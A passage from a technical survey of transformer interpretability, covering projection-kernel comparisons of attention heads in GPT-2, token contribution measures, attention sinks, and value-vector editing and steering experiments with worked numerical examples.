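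In the running example, the head writes into the plane of the second and third coordinates and reads from the plane of the first and second. The principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so the kernel is 1. This is not a meaningful overlap, because any two planes in three dimensions share a line, and the kernel averages 2 × 2 / 3 = 1.33 for random planes.

For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional residual stream, the projection kernel averages 64 × 64 / 768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of only about 0.11. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses this random baseline as a common reference but warns against treating it as a significance test. In GPT-2 small, even for the type of weight pairing closest to random, the spread of values differs from that of the theoretical distribution, so a value well above 5.3 need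 not indicate a special relationship between two heads.

### How well the kernel recovers known connections

The study ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by each measure and checked how early the 36 heads with known roles in IOI-style tasks appeared in each ranking. A higher score in the table means that these heads appeared earlier. Since a quarter of the heads have known roles, an uninformative ranking would score about 0.25.

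| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 |

The kernel outperformed the composition score in every column. Of the kernel's top 60 pairs, 20 for each type of connection, 18 joined two heads with known roles, compared with three of the composition score's top 60. The kernel's list included connections from inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6 and two backup name movers. When the researchers simplified the model's weights without altering its output, the kernel's list changed little, while the composition score's list no longer contained any pair of heads with known roles.

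For value composition, though, the kernel did only slightly better than chance. The two measures that did better, Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, don't test whether one head can read what another writes. Rotating everything the earlier head writes into directions the later head doesn't read would leave both scores unchanged. These measures probably do well because their top pairs are concentrated in late layers, where many of the known heads are. The benchmark gives credit for finding heads with known roles, which is easier than finding the connections between them.

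Only one of the kernel's top 20 pairs for value composition joined two heads with known roles, and it was not the connection from head 3.0 to head 7.9 that Merullo and colleagues had found. It isn't surprising that the kernel missed this connection, because the channel has only one or two dimensions. If two otherwise random subspaces share one direction exactly, the kernel averages about 6.2 instead of 5.3, a small change compared with the variation among real heads. The kernel is better suited to detecting broad overlap than narrow channels, for which single components work better.

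The results for other models were similar. In BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the kernel had a higher average than the composition score across the three types of connection. However, the composition score did slightly better on value composition in the Qwen model.

### Head 4.7 as a hub

Head 4.7 (L4H7 in the study) stood out in the kernel's diagram of GPT-2 small. The outputs of many earlier heads overlapped more with its value matrix than with that of any other later head. Its output also overlapped strongly with what many later heads read, especially through their keys. The researchers suspected that 4.7 attends to its own position, and checked this on random sequences of 100 tokens repeated once. On average, it gave its own position 36% of its attention. This was the sixth-highest share in the model, well below head 0.3's 97%. Most of the other high scorers were in the first few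 layers.

To the extent that head 4.7 attends from a token to itself, it moves no information between tokens. It could copy what earlier heads wrote at that position into directions that later heads read. But the residual stream already carries that information forward, and the study doesn't show what head 4.7 adds.

Head 4.7 could also erase the signal instead of passing it on. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some heads attend mostly to their own position and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, which may delete information. The kernel has the same value for a head that passes a signal on and a head that erases it, because changing the sign of a matrix leaves its subspaces unchanged. Checking the eigenvalues of 4.7's OV matrix, and removing the head while the model runs on real text, would help show which of these it does.

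### A possible channel and its use

For a particular text, the information that reaches position i from position j through position k is

a_ik(2) a_kj(1) x_j M_1 M_2

where a(1) and a(2) are the attention weights of the earlier and later heads, and normalisation between the layers is left out. Weight comparisons cover only M_1 M_2. Even a perfect match carries almost nothing if the later head gives position k a weight of 0.01, or if x_j has no component along the directions that the earlier head reads. An MLP or another head may also write the opposite vector at position k before the later head reads it.

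A component can overlap strongly with a later head's weights and still have little effect on a given task. Component 8.3.0 of head 8.3 overlaps more strongly with mover head 9.9's QK matrix than any component of the other earlier heads, yet removing it changed the inhibition score on IOI by less than 0.01. Merullo and colleagues found signs that it is used elsewhere. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", head 8.3 gave nouns that suited the verb about 35% of its attention, and unsuitable ones about 5%. Adding a large multiple of 8.3's write direction to the residual stream on ordinary text raised 9.9's attention to the token that 8.3 attended to, but only from 9% to 12% on average and inconsistently across examples.

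Elhage and colleagues measured how much a two-layer model without MLPs used value composition by running it repeatedly with frozen attention. In the first frozen run, they saved each head's output but kept it out of the residual stream, so only the direct path from the token embeddings affected the predictions. In the second, they inserted the saved outputs, which added the effects of individual heads but not the effects of one head acting on another's output. In the third, they inserted the outputs saved from the second run, which added paths through two heads, and the resulting change in loss measured the contribution of value composition. The change was small, although they expected that virtual heads might matter more in larger models.

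## Measuring what each token contributes on real text

A head's weights determine which directions it can carry, but how much each token contributes to a particular output also depends on the text. The simplest measure of a token's contribution is its attention weight. One refinement also accounts for the length of the value vector, and a second adds its direction. Both use projected value vectors, because the lengths and angles of raw ones depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Below, p_j is the projected value vector x_j M, so a head's output at position i is h_i = Σ_j a_ij p_j.

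### Weight times length

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* measured a_ij ‖p_j‖, the length of token j's term in this sum, in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. In an average head, the standard deviation of ‖p_j‖ was 22% of its mean. In the most uneven head, ‖p_j‖ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The correction mattered most for BERT's separator token. In 2019, Clark and colleagues reported that heads put a lot of attention on separators, but that changing those weights didn't affect the model's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect. Separators contributed little once the researchers multiplied the attention weights by ‖p_j‖, which supports this idea. Across heads and positions, the rank correlation between a separator's attention weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, so the two largely offset each other.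 The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

Common words also have shorter vectors in BERT. When words were ordered from most to least common, a word's position had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its average vector length, but only 0.06 with its average attention weight. Special tokens and punctuation don't explain the correlation with length, which was still 0.69 without them.

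One experiment tested both measures on a German-to-English translation model, using an outside reference list of which German word corresponds to which English word. For each English word the model had just read, the predicted match was the German word with either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

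Length was less reliable for choosing a layer. The layer with the longest weighted vectors was the best one when the target was the English word just read, but when the target was the next English word, that layer had an error rate of 83.0%, compared with 41.4% for the best layer.

Lengths also don't show when opposite vectors cancel, and the value bias can lengthen some vectors and shorten others.

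### Adding direction

The contribution weight of Cunningham and Cirone measures how far each token's term extends in the direction of the output:

c_ij = (h_i · a_ij p_j) / ‖h_i‖²

These weights sum to one because their numerators add up to the dot product of h_i with Σ_j a_ij p_j. That sum equals h_i, so the total is ‖h_i‖² / ‖h_i‖² = 1. Unlike attention weights, these weights can be negative, because a token's vector can have a negative dot product with the output.

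For example, suppose a head gives half its attention to each of two tokens, with projected value vectors (3, 0) and (−1, 1). The output is (1, 0.5), and the measures compare as follows:

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight × length | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| Contribution weight | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The first token supplies 120% of the output's length, and the second takes 20% away. Writing the dot product in terms of the angle between the two vectors separates the contribution weight into three factors:

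c_ij = a_ij × (‖p_j‖ / ‖h_i‖) × cos(h_i, p_j)

For the second token, these are 0.5, 1.26 and −0.32.

A contribution weight measures a token's contribution along only one direction, that of the head's total output. In the example, the second token supplies all of the output's second coordinate, even though that token's contribution weight is negative. If a later layer reads only that coordinate, the second token is the only one that affects it.

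The weights also become unstable when the output vector is short. If two tokens each receive half the attention and have the one-dimensional values 1 and −0.9, the output is 0.05 and the contribution weights are 10 and −9. If the values cancel exactly, the weights are undefined. The weights are therefore poorly suited to studying heads whose outputs are close to zero.

Cunningham and Cirone also define a version that replaces h_i in the formula with the summed output of all heads in the layer. The weights then sum to one over all heads and tokens together, so a head that writes little gets a small total weight. This is the version they tested.

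### Removing values to test the measures

If a measure identifies the tokens that matter, removing the values it ranks highest should damage the model badly, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should do little harm. Cunningham and Cirone tested this on four open models of similar size (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B). They used school mathematics problems from GSM8K and educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, cut to at most 512 tokens.

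They scored each token in each head by averaging a measure over that token's own position and all later ones. Then, in every layer, they set the projected values of the highest- or lowest-scoring fraction of tokens to zero. They worked through the layers in order, so each removal also changed the input to later layers. They measured the resulting change in perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, which is lower for a better model.

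They compared four measures: the attention weight, the weight times length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. Attention weights did worst. Multiplying by length helped, dividing by the output length helped slightly more, and including direction helped most. On four question-answering and text-completion tests, LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates when they used contribution weights to choose which values to remove.

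The definition doesn't guarantee this result. Zeroing a single value changes the head's output by a vector of length a_ij ‖p_j‖, so if only the size of that change mattered, weight times length should do best. Direction probably matters because the procedure removes many values at once. Vectors that point in unrelated directions partly cancel, so removing them together changes the output by less than the sum of their lengths, while the effects of removing vectors that point along the output add up.

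The advantage was smaller with one ranking for all layers than with a separate ranking for each layer. The test used absolute values, so it didn't show whether tokens with negative contributions play a different role from those with positive ones.

The main test also left out attention sinks. Cunningham and Cirone did not remove any token whose vector had a cosine above 0.95 with that of the beginning-of-text token. In a separate test, they allowed sinks to be removed. Ranking by attention weight put the sinks at the top, and removing the top-ranked values made the models collapse immediately. Ranking by contribution weight put the sinks lower, so the damage grew more gradually.

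Cunningham and Cirone count this in favour of contribution weights because sinks carry no meaning. But by the test's standard, a ranking is better if removing its top values does more damage, and the values ranked highest by attention weights included some that the models couldn't do without. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, which most of the measures ranked low, and its performance fell early when the researchers removed low-ranked values. Contribution weights therefore rank ordinary tokens well, but a sink with a low contribution can still be important.

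### Which factor determines a contribution

Cunningham and Cirone next asked which of the three factors accounts for the differences between contribution weights. They fitted the contribution weight as a constant times either one factor or the product of two. The table gives R², the share of the variance that each fit explains, for LLaMA-3.1-8B on FineWeb-Edu.

| Factors used | First token | Later tokens | All tokens |
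|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.079 | 0.449 | 0.055 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cosine with output | 0.518 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Attention × length | 0.157 | 0.579 | 0.489 |
| Attention × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 | 0.305 |
| Length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

Attention alone explains less than half the variance for later tokens, and adding direction raises the share to 0.834. For the first token, attention alone explains almost none of the variance, while length and direction together explain 0.725 of it. The results on mathematics problems were similar.

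The contribution weight is the product of all three factors, so the R² for that product would be 1 by definition. The regression therefore explains only the metric. The removal test provides the causal evidence about the model's behaviour.

The first token's attention weight can still matter despite the low R². R² measures how well a factor accounts for variation, and a factor that hardly varies can't account for much of it. If a head always gave the first token 70% of its attention, that weight would scale every contribution from the token but explain none of the differences between them.

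On average, the first token received 70.8% of the attention in LLaMA-3.1-8B but contributed 14.2% of a layer's output. In the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the figures were 63.2% and 24.3%. The published figures for the 3-billion-parameter model are identical to those for the 8-billion-parameter model, which suggests that one set was copied by mistake.

### Sinks with small values

The usual explanation of attention sinks is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to add still has to attend somewhere. On this account, the sink is passive. Its value vector is very short, so a head that attends to it writes almost nothing.

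Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that a head which does this must have a sink with a short vector. Suppose the head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, its output is no longer than δ, and no projected value vector is longer than V. The other tokens together can cancel at most εV, so the sink's own term can't be longer than δ + εV. Dividing by the smallest possible attention weight gives

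‖p_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink gets 95% of the attention, V = 1 and the output is no longer than 0.05, the sink's vector can't be longer than about 0.11. With less attention on the sink, the limit is looser and cancellation can matter more.

Measurements in language models fit this picture. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) examined five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. The median length of the sink's value vector was between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head. These are lengths of raw value vectors, so the exact ratios depend on each head's coordinates, but the choice of coordinates is unlikely to explain the same pattern in all five models.

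Changing the softmax gives more direct evidence about why sinks exist. One variant adds 1 to the denominator, so the attention weights can sum to less than 1 and a head can write little without a sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), this reduced attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

A source with a short value vector can still make a large contribution if its attention weight is very large. Mudarisov and colleagues classified each head by the source that most often had the largest product of attention weight and value vector length. In some of the models, heads where this source was the sink were the most common type.

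Some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. Fesser and colleagues call these broadcast sinks, because every position that attends to one receives roughly the same vector. They found both broadcast sinks and sinks with short value vectors in DINOv2-G, a large image model. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, others had value vectors of normal length, and the head's outputs at different positions were nearly multiples of a single vector. Both kinds appear as a vertical stripe in attention plots.

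Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the final representation of the image. For sinks with short value vectors, setting the value to zero or replacing it with another sink's value made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value disrupted the representation. The representation was also sensitive to removing the contribution of broadcast sinks. This is good evidence that the image model has both kinds of sink, though it doesn't show how common each is in language models.

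*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, and notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions. Sinks aren't always the first token, so *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests finding them by looking for high attention combined with short value vectors. This is practical, but a study that does so can't then report that sinks have short value vectors as a finding, because it selected them for that property.

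### Whether sinks oppose other tokens

Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks both absorb attention and cancel the combined contribution of many irrelevant tokens. They propose that these contributions, each with a small attention weight, would otherwise add up because the tokens' value vectors share a direction. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the projected value vectors of tokens other than the first had an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another and about −0.2 with the first token's. Mudarisov and colleagues also found negative cosines, with medians of about −0.1 to −0.2, in all five of their models.

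To test whether the sink's value matters, Cunningham and Cirone multiplied it by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30. Over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens from FineWeb-Edu, perplexity rose steadily as the value shrank. Shrinking it should have been harmless if a sink were useful only because it writes nothing.

The test shows that these models depend on the sink's value, but not that they depend on its opposition to other tokens. Since attention weights sum to one, the head's output can also be written as

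h_i = p_1 + Σ_j>1 a_ij (p_j − p_1)

In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself. Its value vector is therefore the same in every text that starts with the same token, such as a beginning-of-text marker. In this form, the head always writes the constant p_1, and the other tokens move the output away from it. This description gives exactly the same output without requiring any contributions to cancel.

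Shrinking p_1 removes part of that constant, which later layers may rely on. Wang and colleagues suspected the same problem with zero ablation in the IOI task. A more specific test would remove only the part of p_1 that points against the other tokens' average, and compare the damage with that from removing an equally long part perpendicular to that average. If the opposition itself matters, removing the opposing part should do more damage.

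As a second piece of evidence, Cunningham and Cirone drew a cone around the average direction of the ordinary values, wide enough to contain 90% of them. The shortest head outputs lay outside the cone with the sink present and moved inside it when they set the sink's value to zero. This is largely to be expected, because without the sink the output is a sum of ordinary values with no negative weights, and any such sum of vectors inside the cone is also inside it. The result confirms that the sink changes the direction of short outputs, but it doesn't show that the model benefits from the change.

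*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) also gives a reason not to treat short vectors as irrelevant. In models that handle several kinds of input, such as sound and images, rotating head outputs towards the sink's value direction improved performance. This suggests that the direction is useful, but the result concerns adding more of it, and the gain may have nothing to do with its opposition to other tokens.

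### Where a head's output is shortest

If a sink's value vector were exactly zero, the output would shrink steadily as the sink received more attention, reaching zero when the sink received all of it. Cunningham and Cirone found that the output is often shortest well before that point, and they attribute this to the sink's value vector opposing those of other tokens.

Their model of the output length depends on three quantities. Let s be the length of the sink's value, κ the length of the weighted average of the other values, and γ the dot product of that average with the sink's value. If the sink has attention weight a, then

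‖h‖² ≈ a² s² + 2a(1 − a)γ + (1 − a)² κ²

The model assumes that κ and γ stay about the same whatever the sink's attention weight. Straight-line fits support this in most layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, with a median R² above 0.7. The paper's main text describes κ as the average length of the other value vectors, but the derivation requires the length of their average, which is shorter because the vectors partly cancel.

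The slope at a = 1 is 2(s² − γ), which is positive if γ is less than s². In that case, the output was already getting longer as a approached 1, so it must have been shortest earlier. Opposition means that γ is negative, which satisfies this condition, but γ can also be zero or slightly positive. Cunningham and Cirone state an equivalent condition in an appendix, though their main argument presents opposition as the cause.

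When γ is also less than κ², the minimum lies at

a = (κ² − γ) / (κ² − 2γ + s²)

For illustration, let the ordinary values have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another. The average of many such values, equally weighted, has a length of about 0.45. If the sink's value has length 0.2, its angle to the ordinary values has these effects:

| Cosine of sink with ordinary values | Sink attention at shortest output | Shortest output |
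|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Even when the sink's value is at right angles to the other values, the output is shortest before the sink takes all the attention, at 83%. As the sink's attention rises, the output moves along the straight line from the average of the other values to the sink's value, and the point on this line closest to zero usually lies between its two ends. With the cosine of −0.2 that Cunningham and Cirone measured, the minimum comes earlier and the output gets shorter, so opposition strengthens the effect. But an early minimum alone is not evidence of opposition, and it doesn't show that heads use this point.

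### A sink with no content

In diffusion language models, researchers could force the sink's value to be zero. These models start from a text made entirely of mask tokens and fill it in over several steps. Every position can attend to every other, so no token is visible to all positions while attending only to itself. As a result, the sink moves between steps, often to a mask token.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 sink tokens with 10,000 others in each of two such models, LLaDA and Dream. The sinks' raw value vectors were shorter on average, at 2.36 against 7.60 for the other tokens in LLaDA and 3.15 against 7.79 in Dream. They then gave a diffusion model a fixed sink, an extra token that every position can attend to but that attends only to itself. Starting from Qwen2.5 language models, they trained versions with and without the extra token on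 the same amount of text.

In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, rose from 35.2% to 48.9%. Accuracy rose from 44.7% to 55.5% on an easy science test but fell from 40.3% to 37.8% on a test of social reasoning. The gains were smaller in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where HellaSwag accuracy rose from 59.5% to 61.3%. Placing the token at the end of the text worked about as well as placing it at the start, and using two or four tokens brought no clear further benefit.

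The most informative version for the debate about sinks set the extra token's value vector to zero in every layer throughout training. It could then neither oppose the other tokens nor supply a constant. Compared with the ordinary extra token, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on all five tests reported:

| Test | No extra token | Ordinary extra token | Zero-value token |
|---|---|---|---|
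| Science, easy | 44.7% | 55.5% | 55.7% |
| Science, hard | 27.1% | 32.2% | 32.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 31.3% | 33.8% | 32.9% |
| HellaSwag | 35.2% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Physical common sense | 55.3% | 63.4% | 64.1% |

Zhang and colleagues don't report how much these results vary between training runs, so the small differences between the last two columns probably mean little. The similarity between those columns supports the passive account, since a place to put unneeded attention was enough to produce the gains.

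This result doesn't contradict the rise in perplexity in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the researchers shrank the sink's value after training, when the other weights had already adapted to it. The diffusion model trained with a zero value from the start, so its other weights could learn to do anything a non-zero sink would have done. A model can therefore depend on its sink's value even if it would have worked equally well when trained with that value at zero. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two experiments used different kinds of model.

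### Values that split into token and position

In large models, we don't know in advance what each token should contribute. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a small case where we do. A point moves left, right, up or down on a grid, and in the simplest version it must return to its start after 20 steps. A transformer reads up to eight moves and predicts the next one. Predicting well requires the point's position and the number of steps so far.

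In a version of the model with one layer and one head, the attention weights are nearly equal, so after t moves each has a weight of about 1/t. An attention plot says almost nothing about the computation, which depends on the values. The projected value vector of move m at step j is very close to a sum:

p ≈ b + u_m + q_j

Here b is a constant, u_m depends only on the move, and q_j depends only on the step. This sum fits well because the effect of a move hardly depends on when it happens, with interactions between move and step accounting for less than 0.002% of the variance in the values.

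The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so averaging the move vectors gives the average displacement. For example, after right, right and up, the average is two thirds of the "right" vector plus one third of the "up" vector, which represents the displacement (2, 1) divided by 3. The average of the q_j terms is the same for every path of the same length, so later parts of the model can use it to get the number of steps. This average changes roughly with the logarithm of t, although a second direction accounts for about 6% of its variance.

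The researchers found the same near-uniform attention and additive values in models with more heads or layers, and in models trained on two other versions of the task, one with two possible endpoints and one with obstacles.

The architecture largely explains the clean split. A first-layer head reads the sum of a token vector and a position vector, and the OV matrix, being linear, maps each one separately and adds the results. Only the normalisation step can make the two parts interact, so the tiny interaction mainly shows that the normalisation's scaling factor hardly varies here. In later layers of a language model, the residual stream at each token also contains information about its context, so there is no reason to expect such a simple split.

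In this model, contribution weights can also miss an important token. Suppose the point moves right, left and up, and the left–right and up–down vectors are perpendicular. If we leave out the constant and the step vectors, the first two moves cancel and the output is one third of the "up" vector. The contribution weights are then 0, 0 and 1, even though setting the first move's value to zero would make the output represent a point one step to the left of the true position.

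## Editing value vectors while attention stays fixed

To find out whether a model uses what a head carries, a researcher can change the value vectors and see how the output responds. A value-only edit adds some Δv_j to v_j after the model has computed it, and leaves the queries and keys alone. The attention weights in that layer stay the same, so the head's output changes by exactly

Δh_i = Σ_j a_ij Δv_j W_O

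This formula has no softmax, so doubling the edit doubles the change, and editing one token's value vector leaves every other token's contribution unchanged.

Editing the residual stream at position j is much less specific than editing value vectors. It changes the input to the queries, keys and values of every head in the layer, so the heads may attend to different tokens as well as carry different content. The edited vector also reaches later layers directly, whereas a value edit affects them only through the outputs of the edited heads.

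A value edit separates content from routing only within its own layer. The changed output enters the residual stream, and later layers compute their queries and keys from it. An edit in layer 10 can therefore change where the heads of layer 11 attend, and the final answer may depend on that shift. To rule this out, an experimenter has to freeze the later layers' attention too.

The timing of an edit also affects which keys and queries it can change. Language models usually store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so they don't have to recompute them for each new token. If a researcher edits the cached values after the model has processed the prompt, the prompt's keys stay the same in every layer. The edit can still change the queries and keys of new tokens in later layers.

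### Zeroing, replacing, scaling and adding

The running example has value vectors v_1 = (1,0) and v_2 = (0,1), attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and an output matrix that maps (a,b) to (0,a,b). The table shows four edits to the second value vector:

| Edit to v_2 | New v_2 | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0,1) | (0, 0.7, 0.3) |
| Set to zero | (0,0) | (0, 0.7, 0) |
| Replace with v_1 | (1,0) | (0, 1, 0) |
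| Scale by 2 | (0,2) | (0, 0.7, 0.6) |
| Add (1,0) | (1,1) | (0, 1, 0.3) |

Zeroing a single value vector is a form of ablation, and replacing it with one from another text is activation patching. Scaling the vector strengthens or weakens its existing content without changing its direction, as in the test that shrank the attention sink's value. Adding another vector to it can introduce content that the token never had.

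The first three edits don't depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the value vectors, because editing the vectors and then multiplying them all by an invertible matrix R gives the same result as multiplying first and then editing. Adding a fixed list of numbers s does depend on the coordinates. In a copy of the model where every value vector is multiplied by R, the same edit would require adding sR instead of s.

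### The same vector at every position

Suppose a researcher adds one vector s to every value vector that a head can attend to. The new output is

Σ_j a_ij (v_j + s) W_O = h_i + s W_O Σ_j a_ij = h_i + s W_O

because the attention weights sum to one. With s = (1,0), the example head's output shifts by (0,1,0) whether its weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.01 and 0.99. If the researcher adds s only at some positions, the shift is s W_O times the share of attention those positions receive.

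A uniform shift therefore acts like an extra value bias. It moves no information between tokens, so one could bypass the attention layer and add the constant afterwards.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) encountered this equivalence in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, while studying vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They froze all the model's weights and used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, to train a single vector added to the residual stream at one layer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six mathematics benchmarks without the vector, 36.9% with a vector added after the second-to-last layer, and 43.8% after ordinary training of all its weights.

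That layer is convenient to study because only one layer follows it, with no attention after that to freeze. When the researchers added the vector after the last layer's attention, so that only its MLP and the unembedding received it, the model kept more than half of the gain, so the MLP was the main contributor. Feeding the vector to the queries or keys of any single head made little difference, but feeding it to just one value head, V_1, matched the full gain.

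The constant-shift result limits how strongly this supports a value pathway. V_1 receives the same vector at every position, so what it adds is the same whatever the attention weights are. Sinii and colleagues noted this and trained a new vector directly on the residual stream after attention, where it reached 38.8%. In this case, W_V and W_O act as a fixed map that turns one useful vector into another.

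They conclude that the steering leaves attention patterns unchanged, which goes a little beyond the test. Write B for the QK matrix. Adding s to the head's input at every position turns each attention score, before scaling, into

(x_i + s) B (x_j + s)ᵀ = x_i B x_jᵀ + s B x_jᵀ + (x_i + s) B sᵀ

The last term is the same for every source token j, so it cancels in the softmax, except in models that rotate queries and keys by position, where it varies with distance. The middle term comes from the change to the query and differs between source tokens. Steering the residual stream can therefore redirect attention even when it adds the same vector at every token. Sinii and colleagues tested the query and key projections one at a time, so their results don't rule out a combined effect of many heads.

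The result was less clear in Llama-3.1-8B. Skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single projection or head accounted for the rest. A vector trained after attention did about as well as the original (19.9% against 20.1%), so the benefit doesn't require the attention layer in this model either.

### Why a constant can help in one task and not in another

The constant-shift result also applies to experiments that steer a head's output. Adding a vector to the averaged value vector at one position is the same as adding it to every value vector in that average. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tried this kind of steering on a reasoning task and also steered the residual stream and MLP outputs. They didn't edit the values of individual source tokens.

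A 3-million-parameter model was trained on number puzzles. Given six numbers and a target, it writes out a search that combines the numbers step by step and backs up from dead ends. For example, with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model can try multiplying 6 by 75, abandon that attempt, then multiply 10 by 50 to get 500 and subtract 75 to reach the target.

Linear classifiers called probes could predict from the model's activations whether its final answer would be correct. By the end of the search, a probe ranked a random successful attempt above a random failed one about 94% of the time, and it did better than chance even near the start. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model along three kinds of direction: the probes' weights, the difference between average activations in successful and failed attempts, and vectors optimised to make correct answers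 more likely.

None of these reliably helped. In the tests on attention heads, each with 256 puzzles, no setting corrected more than five wrong answers. The average-difference direction corrected five wrong answers but spoiled four correct ones, and the optimised direction corrected five and spoiled three. Probe directions applied to all 22 heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering at more points in the search mostly spoiled more answers.

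A net gain of two puzzles in 256 could be chance or a real improvement of 0.8 percentage points, so these results rule out a large benefit but not a small one. The interventions did affect the search, for example by changing its length and how often the model backtracked.

The constant-shift result may explain why a direction can predict success without producing it. Solving the puzzle above requires 10 × 50 instead of 6 × 75, and the next puzzle requires a different move. A vector that is the same for every puzzle contains no information about which numbers to combine. A later MLP could in principle turn the constant shift into a different change for each puzzle, but it would have to get the right move from somewhere else.

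A constant vector probably helped the mathematics models because they could already solve many of the problems and the vector moved them towards a better way of answering. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues found that the vector for the last layer mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. The puzzle model has learned to write searches in only one format, so it may have no better way of answering for a constant vector to bring out.

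### Adding a style to cached values

Adding a vector suits style changes because the desired change is much the same for every request. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) edited the KV cache to make two models write more defensive code, with more error handling and input checks. He ran each model on up to 30 matched pairs of careful and careless code, subtracted the value vectors for the careless code from those for the careful code, and added the difference, scaled by a strength α, to the cached values for a new task.

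He first tried editing the keys as well. At a strength of 1, only 27% of the outputs were still valid code, compared with 100% when he edited only the values. He attributes this to the models rotating keys, but not values, by an angle that depends on position. For example, if each step rotates a key by 90 degrees, the key (1,0) stays (1,0) at position 0 and becomes (0,1) at position 1. Subtracting the second from the first gives (1,−1), although the two keys were identical before rotation. Subtracting two identical values would correctly give zero.

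Rotation distorts the difference between keys from different positions, but this may not be the whole explanation. Keys from the same position all have the same rotation, so their difference is the rotated difference of the original keys. Rotation therefore causes problems only where corresponding tokens in the matched texts are at different positions. Key edits also change the attention scores, which the softmax exponentiates. Raising one score by 5 multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by about 148, whereas the effect of a value edit grows only in proportion to its size.

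The value edits had a moderate effect. Pustovit scored 15 coding tasks from 0 to 9 by searching the code for defensive patterns:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| All layers | 1.93 | 2.47 |
| First third of layers | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Middle third | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| Last third | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| Instructions in the prompt instead | 3.67 | 3.80 |

The edits used the best strength for each model, 2.0 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama. At a strength of 3, 20% of Qwen's outputs were still valid code, compared with all of Llama's.

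Editing the middle layers produces the full gain in Qwen and 80% of it in Llama. Pustovit gives 92% for Llama, but that figure compares total scores, which include the score without any edit. Editing the first third of the layers also produces nearly half of the gain in Qwen, so the contributions of different layers overlap. Pustovit didn't freeze attention, so an edit in the middle layers could work partly by changing where later layers attend.

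The effect appears in both models, but its size is uncertain because there are only fifteen tasks and the scores vary between experiments. In a second test on Qwen at the same strength, the defensive direction raised the score from 0.40 to 1.27, a gain of 0.87, compared with 1.33 in the first test.

Large value edits can interfere with facts in the cache because both share the same values. In a further test, Pustovit stored paragraphs containing the answers to 200 questions and added a direction for a formal, detailed style. At strengths up to 0.7, answers became slightly more formal and accuracy stayed at 72% to 73%, but at a strength of 2, accuracy fell to 40.5%.

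### Scaling a value and scaling its attention

If a researcher multiplies the value of each token j by a number m_j, the head's output becomes

Σ_j a_ij (m_j v_j) W_O = Σ_j (a_ij m_j) v_j W_O

Scaling a value vector therefore acts like scaling its attention weight, except that the new weights don't have to sum to one. In the running example, doubling the second value gives effective weights of 0.7 and 0.6, so the head's output is (0, 0.7, 0.6). Doubling the second attention weight instead and renormalising gives 0.7/1.3 and 0.6/1.3, or about 0.54 and 0.46, so the output is (0, 0.54, 0.46).

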